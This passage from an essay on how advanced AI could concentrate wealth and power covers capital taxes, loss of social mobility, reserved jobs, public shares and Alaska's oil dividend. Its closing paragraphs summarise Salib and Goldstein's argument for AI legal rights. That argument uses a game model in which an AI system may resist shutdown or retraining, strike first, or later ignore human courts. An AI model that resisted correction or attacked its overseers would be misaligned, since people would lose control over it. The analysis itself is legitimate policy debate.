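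Suppose all capital earns 10% a year. One family saves 90% of its income from capital and another saves 40%, so their wealth grows by 9% and 4% a year. If they start with equal wealth, after 50 years the first family is 74 times as rich and the second is 7 times as rich, so the first owns about ten times as much as the second. Both are much better off, but the first can outbid the second for anything scarce, including land and political influence. Trammell and Patel recommend steep taxes on capital or the income from it. They think governments would have to act together, because investors could move their wealth abroad.

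One reply is that fortunes seldom grow at that rate for generations, because heirs divide them, spend them and give them away. But a trust run by an AI system might go on saving indefinitely. Another reply is that a tax on spending would prevent the rich from living much better than everyone else without discouraging investment. The tax would do less to limit their power, since they can control companies without spending the profits on themselves.

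Laine is more worried about people losing the chance to rise. In a chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*, first published under the name L Rudolf L, he argues that it is surprisingly hard to buy talent with money today. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX and had more money for most of that time, but SpaceX attracted better people and achieved far more. Once anyone with money can rent copies of the best AI researcher, a clever newcomer cannot beat a rich incumbent. In the best case he foresees something like a more unequal and unchanging Norway, where everyone lives well but people owe their position to what a relative owned when AI took over. People there could pass the survival test and perhaps live in luxury, but most would have no influence outside their own social circle.

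Barnett and colleagues think owning a little capital would be enough. If the value of capital rose a hundredfold, savings of $10,000 would become $1 million. They concede that people with no savings could be in serious trouble, but consider the risk small for citizens of rich democracies, where governments already redistribute on a large scale. They argue that the rich would have abolished progressive taxes long ago if they controlled politics.

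This is a fair point about the present, but where the rich have failed to stop redistribution, their companies depended on workers who could strike and vote. If owners of capital received nearly all income instead of about 40%, they would have much more to spend on politics and much more to lose from taxes. The argument is also little reassurance for people in countries that own few AI systems, who would depend on the generosity of foreign voters.

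### Protections that people could build

Governments could reserve some jobs for humans. For example, an Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars community colleges from using AI as the only instructor for a course. Legislators and courts would have to keep such a rule in force even though colleges could save money without it and students could learn from an AI tutor elsewhere. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people would keep more influence by reserving jobs in which refusing orders matters, such as soldier, police officer and senior official. But a government in an arms race would be most eager to automate those same jobs.

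Public ownership would give people an income that did not depend on a job. In 2021 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed that large American companies hand over 2.5% of their value each year in shares, which the government would distribute to citizens. If citizens kept every share, they would own about 40% of those companies after 20 years. A country could apply the same idea to data centres and pay its people a dividend from renting out computing power. It is harder for a government to take back shares than to stop an annual payment, but courts would have to enforce the owners' rights, and regulators would have to stop managers from moving the profits into other companies.

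Transfers are simpler to set up and easier to cut. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982, under a formula set by law. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the payment to help close a budget gap, and the dividend fell from $2,072 to $1,022 a person. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. The cut went through even though the dividend was popular and nearly every adult in Alaska receives it and can vote. Future governments would have to choose each year to keep paying, and writing a payment into a constitution would make it last longer only if officials obeyed the constitution.

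Legal rights for AI systems could also protect humans, a case the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that if humans can switch off or retrain an AI system whose goals differ from theirs, the system may resist, and each side has a reason to strike first. In a simple game that models this problem, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

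Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue when someone breaks them. An AI system could then earn money by working for people and spend it on its own goals, while people gained from its work. If this trade raised the payoff for peace to 5, a side that expected the other not to attack would do better by not attacking either. Both would still attack if each expected the other to, so the rights would have to be credible. An AI system has little reason to trust a contract that its owner can cancel by erasing the system.

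The proposal works best while AI systems need people, for instance to maintain power stations or build data centres. If human work became worthless to them, the payoff from peace could fall back below 4. AI systems with property rights could also save, invest and outbid people for land, so the law that made an attack less likely might speed up people's loss of economic power. Human courts could enforce the contracts at first, but enforcement would later depend on AI systems accepting judgments that they had the power to ignore.
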